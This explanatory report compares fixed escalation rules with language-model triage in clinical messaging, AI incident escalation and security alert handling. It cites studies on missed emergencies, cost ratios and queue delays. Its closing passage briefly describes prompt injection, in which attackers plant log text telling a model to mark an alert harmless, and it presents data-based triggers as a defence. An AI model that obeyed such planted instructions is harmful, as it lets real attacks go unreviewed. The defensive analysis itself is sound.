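Many triggers depend on a language model to recognize what the patient has described, and the model may miss some of it. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT fully recognized the warning signs in 80.0% of 60 responses, Gemini in 70.0% and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 56.7%. The chatbots with better recognition also under-triaged less, with rates of 10.0%, 15.6% and 22.2% respectively, in 90 responses each. This would be expected if overlooked signs lead to low urgency levels, but three chatbots are too few to establish a link. A model that only had to list symptoms might do better, since these chatbots were also writing advice.

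Incomplete recognition reduces coverage. Suppose the invented service has rules for eight of its 10 missed emergencies, but the software finds the necessary symptoms in only 70% of messages. The trigger would fire on 5.6 of the 10 on average, so coverage would be 56% instead of 80%. Coverage could be lower still if one model both assigns the level and extracts the symptoms, because a single misreading can then cause the missed emergency and prevent the trigger from firing.

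Independent extraction could help the floor fire when the model overlooks a symptom. A different model could extract the symptoms, or a plain word search could run alongside the model, with the trigger firing if either finds the symptom. If the model overlooks a symptom in 20% of messages and the word search in 60%, both overlook it in 12% when their failures are unrelated, but in 20% when the word search finds only what the model also finds. In TRACE, a mistranslation affects every later step, so a word search would be most useful on the patient's original text.

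*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a mental health service in which a chatbot, Sona, talks to the user and another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, reads the complete transcript afterwards. If Claude finds evidence of suicidal thoughts or imminent harm, it alerts a clinician, who assesses the risk. Notes from earlier conversations provide context but cannot trigger an alert by themselves. Claude can catch Sona's mistakes, but only after the conversation has ended. It may also share some of Sona's weaknesses, as different models often do.

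### Facts that patients leave out

No extraction method can find a symptom that the patient did not mention. *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, by Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a randomized study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public decided what care to seek in medical scenarios. The language model gave accurate triage advice when it worked on the scenarios alone, but accuracy dropped sharply when people entered the information. Some entered incomplete information or misinterpreted the model's first answer. The model also contributed to the drop by focusing too narrowly on a single term or responding inconsistently to similar symptoms.

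Even physicians working from a written case sometimes enter the wrong symptoms. In the Swedish test, Ilicki and colleagues discarded 58 of 448 trials (13%) because the physician had left out a symptom or added one. In one, the case described pain and swelling in an arm after an operation, and the physician added sudden weakness, which raised the urgency to the top level. In every discarded trial, the checker's level was appropriate for the symptoms entered. Excluding these trials makes sense for testing the rules, but a real patient who forgets a symptom can still get the wrong level. The checker's 94% safety score, the share of trials in which its level was not too low, therefore applies only when the answers match the case.

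If a message omits a key fact, both the model and the floor can fail, because both work from that message. The most direct remedy is to ask for the missing fact. Nurses at the Indian service learn to do this, but TRACE does not. Sona has instructions to ask directly about safety when several indirect signs occur together, such as hopelessness, withdrawal and giving away possessions. A fixed question is more dependable than an instruction to a model. For example, software could require an answer about breathing at rest before it accepts a low urgency level for anyone with a cough and a heavy chest. If the patient does not reply, the software can apply the fallback instead of assuming "no".

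The patient's record can also supply some facts, but it may be out of date. Jagga and colleagues warn that many of their rules give the wrong result if the recorded stage of pregnancy is outdated and the message does not mention the stage.

### Measuring coverage on past misses

A team needs a collection of the model's own misses to measure coverage. With a 5% miss rate, running the model on 600 known emergencies would produce about 30 misses. The team might use 15 of these to write and widen its rules and keep the other 15 unseen.

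If the triggers then fire on 12 of the 15 unseen misses, the estimated coverage is 80%, with an exact 95% interval of 52% to 96%. By the formula in the previous section, the remaining miss rate is about 1% and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.4%. In the invented service, that means zero to five missed emergencies out of 200, down from 10. So 15 misses are enough to show that the floor helps, but not that it has solved the problem.

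The misses should come from the version of the model that the service uses. As TRACE and LLM-Rules illustrate, a better prompt can remove the misses that the rules would have caught and leave the others. Coverage then falls even though the rules are unchanged and fewer patients are at risk.

Rewriting each missed case as several different patients might describe it, with one fact left out each time, would also test the extraction and the fallback. But 10 versions of one case should still be counted as one case, so that they don't narrow the interval.

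## The cost of over-triage and where to set the floor

A floor with a wide enough trigger can catch every emergency the model misses. The widest trigger covers every contact, so the floor assigns everyone level D. In the invented service, that rule would miss none of the 200 emergencies, but it would put 9,800 other people in the same queue. A useful floor needs a narrower trigger, and how narrow depends on how many needless escalations a service will accept to catch one missed emergency.

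### Escalating everyone

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared their results with a rule that sends every patient to an emergency department. Half of their 50 invented cases needed to go immediately, so the rule would be right in 50% of cases and miss no emergencies, but it would send the other 25 patients needlessly.

Six chatbots answered each case three times, and 80.7% to 94.0% of the answers were right. Going by the published rates, the chatbots missed the emergency in six of 450 answers and needlessly sent a patient to the emergency department in five of another 450. Over-triage affected 2.7% to 10.7% of answers, depending on the chatbot, but it mostly meant an outpatient visit for someone who could have stayed at home.

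The rule's accuracy is 50% only because of the mix of cases. In the invented service, where 2% of contacts are emergencies, the same rule would be right 2% of the time.

Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark from a company that builds clinical software, gives a rule of this kind a score of zero by design. The model reads a synthetic patient's symptoms and history and may flag one dangerous condition. Failing to flag a serious case costs 7 points, flagging the wrong danger costs 1, and flagging a benign case costs 1. Serious and benign cases count equally, and the score is

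100 × (1 − model's average cost / average cost of flagging everyone for a possible heart attack)

| Policy | Cost per serious case | Cost per benign case | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone for a possible heart attack | 0.74 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Flag everyone with the right danger | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 42.7 |
| Never flag anyone | 7 | 0 | 3.50 | −301.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, the highest-scoring model | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 73.5 |

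Llama 3.1 8B missed 49.4% of the serious cases and scored −116.6, so it did worse than flagging everyone.

The penalty for naming the wrong danger matters less in triage, because a nurse will look at an escalated patient whatever the label. Without that penalty, flagging everyone would have a loss of 0.50, and 17 of the 20 models would still do better. The exact ranking deserves some caution, because two of the ranked models produced the reference ratings that Cortico used to check its rules.

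A system can also escalate everyone by accident. In Karnam and Joshi's self-harm screening experiment, the software escalated every text in both datasets when it could make only 10 or 50 calls at each stage, because it could never rule out enough labels within that limit.

### The probability that justifies an escalation

Let *p* be the probability that a case is an emergency, *C*_under the cost of missing an emergency, and *C*_over the cost of a needless escalation. Escalating costs (1 − *p*) × *C*_over on average, and not escalating costs *p* × *C*_under. Escalation is therefore the cheaper choice when

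*p* × *C*_under > (1 − *p*) × *C*_over

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_over / (*C*_over + *C*_under)

If a miss is as bad as a needless escalation, the probability threshold for escalating is 50%. If a miss is seven times as bad, as in MedSafe-Dx, the threshold is 12.5%, and if it is 49 times as bad, the threshold is 2%.

That last figure is the share of emergencies in the invented service. With no other information about the contacts, escalating everyone is better than escalating no one only if the penalty for a miss is more than 49 times the penalty for a needless escalation. At a ratio of 7, the 200 misses would add 1,400 penalty points and the 9,800 needless escalations would add 9,800, so escalating no one would be better. MedSafe-Dx ranks escalating everyone higher because serious cases make up half of its total weight. Emergencies also make up half the Nigerian fever cases, where Gabriel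 and Olawuyi found that referring everyone immediately beat all three models under one of their three sets of penalties.

Cortico derived its 7:1 ratio from the common tolerance of about 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage, and calls the ratio provisional. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* gives the American College of Surgeons' limit on over-triage in trauma as 25% to 35%, which would put the ratio between 5:1 and 7:1. But these ratios are based on the error rates hospitals tolerate, which don't measure how much harm each error does.

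No single ratio would suit every service, because *C*_over depends on what happens after the escalation. It is a trip to hospital for a consumer chatbot, but may be a few minutes of a nurse's time for a clinic's message queue. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* notes that over-triage may be relatively high in emergency settings where rapid scans and other tests let staff lower the urgency level afterwards.

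Even when nobody tells a model how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral, its triage decisions imply a ratio. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, estimated these ratios on the cases from the ChatGPT Health test. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a triage decision. A model that starts sending patients to hospital at a stated probability of 10% acts as if a missed emergency were nine times as bad as a needless referral. The ratios varied substantially between models and changed with the amount of reasoning, so a clinic that switches models may change its trade-off without intending to.

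In the main analysis, the models' probabilities separated emergencies from other cases well, with a randomly chosen emergency getting a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. When the prompt described a miss as five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals.

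Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference against over-referral explains much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage. That is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the product caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers also could not test the product itself, and their main analysis relies on the same 64 variants of two emergency scenarios.

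### The price of a rescued case

An escalation floor ignores the model's estimate of *p*, which is useful because in a missed emergency the estimate itself may be wrong.

Costs still matter, but they apply to the whole group of cases that the floor raises. If it adds *N* needless escalations and rescues *R* missed emergencies, it is worth having when

*C*_under / *C*_over > *N* / *R*

The right-hand side is the number of needless escalations per rescue. Neither side includes cases the model already placed at D, because the floor does not change them.

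In the invented service, suppose the model assigns D only to the 190 emergencies it recognizes. A floor that raises 5% of the 9,800 non-emergencies (490 cases) and 8 of the 10 missed emergencies makes about 61 needless escalations per emergency caught. If it catches only 3 of the 10, it makes about 163 per emergency caught. Coverage that low is realistic, since a list of standard danger signs would have caught only 3 of the 23 psychiatric misses.

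At a cost ratio of 7, neither version is worth having. But if a needless escalation only means that a nurse spends five minutes on a message, the floor takes about five hours of nursing time per rescue with eight patients rescued, and about 14 hours with three. Many clinics would consider five hours reasonable for catching an emergency. If every needless escalation sent someone to hospital, 61 visits per rescue would be much harder to justify.

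Needless escalations (*N*) are easier to measure than rescues (*R*). A team can estimate *N* by running the rules over last month's messages and having clinicians check a sample of the cases the rules escalate, but *R* depends on a small collection of known misses. If a floor fires on 8 of 10 unseen misses, the exact 95% interval for its coverage is 44% to 97%, so there could be anywhere from about 50 to 110 needless escalations per rescue.

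A floor's average number of needless escalations per rescued patient can also hide a bad rule. Suppose the floor has two rules. One adds 90 needless escalations and rescues six patients, or 15 escalations per rescue. The other adds 400 and rescues two, or 200 per rescue. Dropping the second rule would reduce coverage from 80% to 60% but remove more than four-fifths of the needless escalations.

A team can build its floor one rule at a time, starting with the rule that over-triages the fewest cases for each under-triaged case it catches. For each new rule, the team counts only the cases whose urgency the earlier rules do not already raise. It stops when catching one more under-triaged case would mean over-triaging more cases than the clinic is willing to accept.

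### Longer waits for true emergencies

The added cases also delay the emergencies that the model had already caught. Suppose the 10,000 contacts arrive over 200 working hours, and one nurse handles the level D cases in order of arrival, taking 10 minutes each on average. If cases arrive at random and handling times vary randomly around that average, a standard formula from queueing theory gives

average wait = *λ* / [*μ*(*μ* − *λ*)]

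where *λ* is the number of level D cases arriving per hour and *μ* is the number the nurse can handle per hour, here six. The table compares no floor with floors that each rescue eight patients but add different numbers of needless escalations.

| Needless escalations | Level D cases | Share that are emergencies | Share of nurse's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no floor) | 190 | 100% | 16% | 2 minutes |
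| 245 | 443 | 45% | 37% | 6 minutes |
| 490 | 688 | 29% | 57% | 13 minutes |
| 735 | 933 | 21% | 78% | 35 minutes |
| 980 | 1,178 | 17% | 98% | about 9 hours |

Doubling the needless escalations from 490 to 980 makes the average wait about 40 times as long, because the nurse has almost no spare time left to clear a backlog. (The last row is a long-run average, and in practice someone would call for help well before waits got that long.) A floor that works well in a quiet week could therefore cause serious delays in a busy one.

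The time spent on each false alarm matters as much as the number of false alarms. If the nurse could dismiss each one in an average of two minutes instead of 10, the average wait with 490 false alarms would be 2.4 minutes. A quick first look at cases raised by the floor would prevent most of the delay in this example.

Without that first look, the floor with 490 needless escalations adds about 11 or 12 minutes to the wait of every emergency. Whether this is acceptable depends on how long the missed patients would otherwise have waited, which could be a day in a message queue. In that case, the floor would save 192 hours of waiting for the eight patients it catches and add about 37 hours in total for the 190 others.

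The comparison is less favorable to a floor inside a hospital, where under-triage may delay care by only minutes. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,929 patients who had bleeding around the brain, a tear in the aorta or a major heart attack. Under-triaged patients with an aortic tear had their CT scan ordered 8.9 minutes later and their medication 33.3 minutes later. For bleeding around the brain, the delays were 2.4 and 17.6 minutes. A floor that made every emergency wait 11 minutes longer could delay a patient's care about as much as under-triage does, and it would affect far more patients.

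Sax and colleagues found no significant difference in how soon under-triaged and correctly triaged heart attack patients got an electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity. They suggest that hospitals perform ECGs for these patients so quickly and consistently that the triage level hardly matters. A floor could similarly require a fast test or a fixed question instead of assigning the top level. A false alarm would then take only the time needed for the test.

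### Alert fatigue and ignored advice

There is less evidence about how people react to needless escalations. Karnam and Joshi warn of alert fatigue, in which staff who see too many false alarms become less responsive to real ones. They cite Ancker and colleagues' 2017 study of alerts in clinical software, but their own experiment involved no staff.

Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that over-triage may reduce users' trust in a chatbot's advice. They cite a paper by Shekar and colleagues for this, but its title begins *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, which suggests the opposite problem. Weilnhammer and colleagues' own test had no users. Neither experiment measured whether needless referrals crowd emergency departments, or whether someone who goes to hospital unnecessarily ignores the next warning. These harms are plausible, but their size in language-model triage is unknown.

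A floor could do more harm than good if it causes the nurse to overlook even a small share of level D cases. Suppose that without a floor, she responds promptly to all 190 emergencies at level D. The floor raises the number of emergencies at that level to 198 but mixes them with 490 false alarms. If she overlooks more than 4% of level D cases, she will respond promptly to fewer emergencies than she did without the floor. If the floor moves only three more emergencies to level D, the limit is about 1.6%. The same arithmetic applies to a consumer chatbot whose users stop following its advice. A clinic should therefore measure how quickly staff open level D cases before and after it introduces a floor.

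### Fixed floors and adjusted thresholds

A team can adjust how the model's output translates into urgency levels instead of adding rules. Weilnhammer and colleagues tried this with the psychiatric chatbots, which mostly erred by being too cautious. For each chatbot, they fitted a conversion that could, for example, turn its C answers into B but could never reverse the order of two levels. They fitted the conversions to answers about messages written by Claude Opus 4.6, then applied them to answers about new messages that GPT-5.4 wrote from the same vignettes.

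Average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%. All 13 chatbots in this comparison became more accurate, and none caught fewer emergencies. The conversions worked because the chatbots ranked the cases fairly well but set the boundaries between levels in the wrong places. A floor could not have produced this improvement, because nearly all the errors were over-triage. But both sets of messages described the same 112 vignettes, so the result does not show that the conversions would work for new patients.

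Adjusting thresholds can also reduce misses. A threshold applies to the model's assessment of the whole message, so it can catch a patient whose general deterioration no rule covers. Most of the measured misses were only one level too low, and these are the ones a small threshold shift is most likely to catch. A threshold on the model's probabilities can be more selective than converting one letter to another, which would move every C case to D to correct one missed emergency.

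However, those probabilities are often inaccurate. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that gave probabilities for four triage actions. The average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy ranged from 13 to 32 percentage points. A team that escalated every case with a stated probability above 12.5% could therefore be applying a very different threshold from the one it intended.

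The team can avoid this by choosing the cutoff that works best on cases with known answers. The probabilities then only need to rank cases correctly. But a cutoff chosen this way may not work as well on new cases. You et al. chose two cutoffs that kept false positives to at most 10% on one set of cases, but on another set they got 16 and 15 false positives out of 98. These cutoffs determined whether to ask the patient for more information, not whether to escalate, but a cutoff for emergencies could also exceed its false-positive limit on new cases. Changing the wording of the question also changed 15 to 17 of 135 decisions, depending on the answer format.

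A fixed floor avoids these problems because it doesn't use the model's probabilities. A clinician can read each rule and object to it, and when a rule fires, the record can show why. If the triggers don't rely on the model, they also work the same way after a company updates it, whereas a cutoff fitted to the old version may not suit the new one. Above all, a floor can raise the urgency of a sick patient whom the model confidently classifies as healthy, which no reasonable threshold would do.

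A floor is therefore the better choice when a few signs indicate danger and software can detect them reliably, as with an oxygen reading or a newborn's fever. It also suits a clinic that changes models often or has few cases with known answers. Adjusted thresholds suit a service whose model ranks cases well and whose emergencies rarely have one decisive sign. Unlike a floor, they can also reduce over-triage, but the service needs enough emergencies to check that the new threshold is safe. By the rule of three, it would have to test the threshold on about 300 emergencies without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1%.

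Most services could use both, with the floor applied last so that no adjustment can lower the level it sets.

The team should also recalculate the number of needless escalations per rescue once the new threshold is in place. Suppose the threshold catches 6 of the 10 missed emergencies in the invented service, and the floor fires on 3 of the remaining 4. If the floor still adds 490 needless escalations, the number per rescue rises from about 61 to about 163, even though the floor's rules are the same. Some of the rules that add the most needless escalations per rescue may no longer be worth keeping.

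On the other hand, better thresholds can reduce the model's own false alarms, which gives nurses more time for the cases that the floor adds. The model in the invented service raises no false alarms, but the five best models on MedSafe-Dx each flagged between 27% and 29% of benign patients. An adjusted threshold would help if it removed some of those false alarms without making the model miss more emergencies.

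## Escalation rules outside medicine

A team can tell the model to hand over a case whenever a person should decide, instead of writing a minimum-urgency rule or fitting a threshold. The balance between missed emergencies and needless escalations then depends on the model, and models differ widely. The clearest measurements come from tasks outside medicine.

### When models hand over a decision

In *Act or Escalate*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on decisions with two options. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether readers had labeled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films someone had rated higher. A fifth task, about whom a self-driving car should save, was only a side check. After each prediction, the model chose between acting on it and handing the decision to a person.

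The prompt included an accuracy figure, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had got their loan. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates at different accuracies and read off the accuracy at which the model would escalate half of the cases. Subtracting that accuracy from 100% gives the error probability at which the model starts to escalate more often than not.

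A handover takes up a person's time even if the model was right, so it is the cheaper choice when

probability of error > cost of a handover / cost of an error

Each model's threshold therefore implies how much worse it treats an error than a handover.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the cases | Error probability | Implied cost of an error, in handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 44% | 2.3 |
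| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 19% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 9% | 11.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 47% | 2.1 |

The two Qwen models differ by 25 percentage points, and the two GPT-5 models differ by 38. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini is less cautious than the smaller GPT-5 model. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted line stayed above 50% even at perfect accuracy.

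The thresholds are rough because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. GPT-5-mini also has no results for the film task because of content filters, so its threshold and GPT-5-nano's are based on slightly different sets of tasks.

When the prompt gave no accuracy figure, the models had to rely on their own estimates of their accuracy. The researchers inferred these estimates from the escalation rates and found them too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 too high on toxic comments.

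Some models did better when the prompt stated how bad a wrong answer was compared with escalating. When the prompt said a wrong answer was four times as bad, the right policy was to escalate whenever the probability of error exceeded 25%. The table shows how often two models followed that policy.

| Prompt and settings | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
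| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better still. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to calculate the expected cost of an error from the accuracy given in the prompt. The trained model then chose correctly in at least 98.3% of cases on every task, including the film task, which was not in the training data. But when the prompt gave no accuracy figure, the model generated one, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of four it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

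A patient's message never comes with the probability that the model will misjudge it. This kind of training can teach a model to weigh consequences, but it doesn't help if the model fails to recognize the emergency.

A team that leaves escalation to the model should therefore measure the model's escalation threshold on the team's own cases, and again whenever the model changes. Yamin and colleagues found similar differences between models on the ChatGPT Health cases, so the problem extends beyond loans and films. Even so, the model's own decisions to escalate can supplement minimum-urgency rules in cases the rules don't cover.

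### Ten AI incidents and eight criteria

Fixed criteria have their own weaknesses, which a test on AI incidents illustrates. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote rules for deciding when harm or misuse involving AI needs an international response. Each incident ends as "escalate", "alert" (countries share information or offer support) or "discard". Assessors work through eight criteria in order:

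| Criterion | What the assessors check |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Whether AI contributed. If not, they discard the incident |
| 2. Scope | Whether existing law excludes the field, such as military use. If so, they discard it |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, or loss of the developer's control. Any of these means "escalate", even without confirmed harm |
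| 4. Pattern | Whether earlier incidents share a root cause. If so, they assess the incidents together |
| 5. Harm | The kind of harm, and whether it reaches level 4 or 5 in severity |
| 6. Spread | Whether containing it requires several countries |
| 7. Irreversibility | Whether permanent damage in one country affects others |
| 8. Near miss | Whether a narrowly avoided incident reveals a wider weakness |

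The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents and then varied the details. Five ended as "escalate", including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code. Two ended as "alert" and three as "discard".

Criterion 3 works much like an escalation floor, but it comes after two rules that can discard a case. If criterion 1 discards a case because the cause is still unknown, criterion 3 never applies to it. One discarded incident was an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

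The framework also discarded a possible failure to escalate, in which OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. It excluded the case because AI was a possible way of detecting the danger, not a cause of it. A hospital that recorded only harm caused by its software could likewise overlook missed emergencies.

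According to Gomez and colleagues, a trigger depends on two other layers. Someone must have the relevant data, and definitions must turn that data into something the trigger can test. A gap in either layer stops the trigger from firing, even if its logic is sound.

**Missing data.** A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but not see what that person does next. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer can see the theft but often not the damage, so the rule may not trigger until it is too late to act.

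The severity scale had no suitable descriptions for distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Two incidents, one involving sexualized deepfakes and the other psychological harm from chatbots, therefore reached only level 3 in any category. Both were still rated "escalate" after the researchers grouped many small harms under criterion 4. This seems to conflict with a rule that requires level 4, and it suggests that the results depended partly on the assessors' judgment.

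Some harms also have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger for any such harm would fire constantly and provide no new information. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a normal level and escalating when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. A clinic could monitor its minimum-urgency rules in a similar way, since a sudden drop in how often an oxygen rule fires may mean that the software has stopped receiving the readings.

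The exercise is useful for finding gaps, but it doesn't give a miss rate. The researchers wrote the criteria, chose the ten incidents and judged the results themselves.

### Rules that close security alerts

In computer security, fixed rules often do the opposite of a minimum-urgency rule. A security operations center monitors an organization's computers, using detection rules that raise an alert whenever activity matches a suspicious pattern. One center that researchers measured received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, about 0.01% of them from real attacks. The pressure to close alerts without reading them is therefore much stronger than in a clinic.

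Wazuh's *Alert triage* describes Mobius, a product in which a language model marks each alert as "escalate" or "suppress". Escalated alerts then go through a deeper analysis that groups related ones. Customers can write rules for harmless activity they recognize, such as a nightly backup that always sets off an alert. Wazuh's *Known behavior rules* distinguishes two kinds. A soft rule adds the customer's explanation to the model's prompt and leaves the verdict to the model. A hard rule closes every matching alert before the model runs, and takes precedence if a soft rule also applies.

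In the notation used for the floor, a hard rule means

final level = lowest level if the trigger fires, otherwise the model's level

The consequences of a faulty trigger are reversed:

| | Trigger fires when it shouldn't | Trigger fails to fire when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation floor | Staff check a harmless case | The model's level stands |
| Automatic-closure rule | The software closes a real attack | The model handles a harmless alert |

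Staff also notice a bad minimum-urgency rule, because they see the false alarms and complain. A bad closure rule is harder to notice, because its only visible effect is a shorter queue. If a hard rule closes the alerts, the team also has no model output to compare with the closures afterwards, unless it runs the model on a sample of closed alerts.

Such mistakes can also accumulate through exclusions, which are conditions under which a detection rule raises no alert. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the collection's only protection against a particular kind of attack.

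Whoever is dealing with noisy alerts can solve the immediate problem by adding an exclusion, but nobody is responsible for removing it later, and doing so requires knowing why it was added. Wazuh's rules can have an expiry date, which would help, but the date is optional.

The study counts changes to rules, not attacks that got through, so it cannot say how often exclusions do harm.

### How many attacks end up closed

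Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded activity from a network under attack. GPT-4.1 investigated 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack, using five common methods. It could search the surrounding records before it closed or escalated each alert. The best method wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2%. Another of the five, a majority vote of three investigations, wrongly closed 54.2%.

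Many of the errors resemble those in medical triage, where models treated an absent sign as reassuring. An empty search may only mean that the model looked in the wrong place, but one method closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something.

The researchers then built their own system, AIDA, in which one model proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers designed AIDA after studying the errors on the same alerts they used to test it.

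A simple minimum-urgency rule would have done as well on this sample. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. On another network, harmless traffic could easily trigger the same rules, and a different attack might not trigger them. But the example shows that a model can miss cases that a very crude rule would catch, and that 40.4% is not a general rate for security triage.

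Other published rates are lower:

- *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an investigation agent missed 14 of 475 real threats (2.9%), averaged over ten runs. It puts human analysts at 10% to 15%, but the basis for that range is only unspecified operational data.
- Turcotte and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, report a false-negative rate of 1.36% over millions of alerts in a working center, where their system cut the alerts shown to analysts by 61% over six months. The system learns from analysts' past decisions, so attacks that analysts also overlooked may not count as errors.
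- Rapid7 (2025), a security company, advertises a "99.93% benign alert closure rate" for its product. This says nothing about missed attacks. If only 0.01% of alerts are attacks, a program that closed everything would be right 99.99% of the time.

There are research measurements as well as vendors' claims, but the figure from live use comes from the system's own developers. There seems to be no independently measured rate for a language-model product in daily use, or for hard closure rules. This gap is typical of the field. Of the 87 core studies reviewed in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), only nine had evidence from real operations.

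### Outcomes, delays and adversaries

How far a team can trust a rule depends on whether it learns of the rule's mistakes, how soon it learns of them, and whether someone is trying to cause them.

| Setting | Does the true outcome become known? | How soon? | Can an adversary manipulate the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | Yes | By the arrival date | Little reason to |
| Loan applications | Only for approved loans | Over the life of the loan | Applicants can misstate facts |
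| Messages to a clinic | Often, but the clinic may not hear of it | Hours to weeks | Some patients hide or exaggerate symptoms, but few want to defeat the system |
| AI incidents | Sometimes, and often not to the developer | Varies widely | Attackers hide their actions, and developers may have reasons not to report |
| Security alerts | Only if someone discovers the attack | Often months | Yes, attackers do it deliberately |

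Security is the hardest of these settings. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM report that puts the time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days. A closure rule could keep letting attackers in for most of a year before anyone had reason to question the rule.

Random audits are also much less likely to find a missed attack than a missed emergency in a clinic. In the invented medical service, about one in 980 low-urgency contacts was a missed emergency. If 0.01% of alerts are attacks and a system wrongly closes 3.1% of those, about one alert in 320,000 is a wrongly closed attack. An auditor who read 1,000 closed alerts would have roughly a 0.3% chance of finding one.

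Unlike an illness, an attacker can adapt to the rules used in triage, including closure rules. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U studied exclusions based on a program's location or name and found that an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of them by choosing a suitable filename. Exclusions tied to a protected system folder are safer because the attacker must first gain write access to it. An attacker could similarly exploit a closure rule for a nightly backup by taking over the backup server and working during the same hour.

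An attacker who knows what triggers a minimum-urgency rule can avoid the triggers, or set them off thousands of times to bury the real alert in the queue. The rules may therefore catch a smaller share of this year's attacks than they caught in tests on last year's. Ndichu and colleagues found that few studies had tested their systems against attackers who adapt.

One advantage of a floor over the model here is resistance to prompt injection, in which attackers plant text in log entries that instructs the model to treat an alert as harmless. If the floor's trigger checks the data directly, without a model, those instructions don't affect it and the floor still raises the alert.
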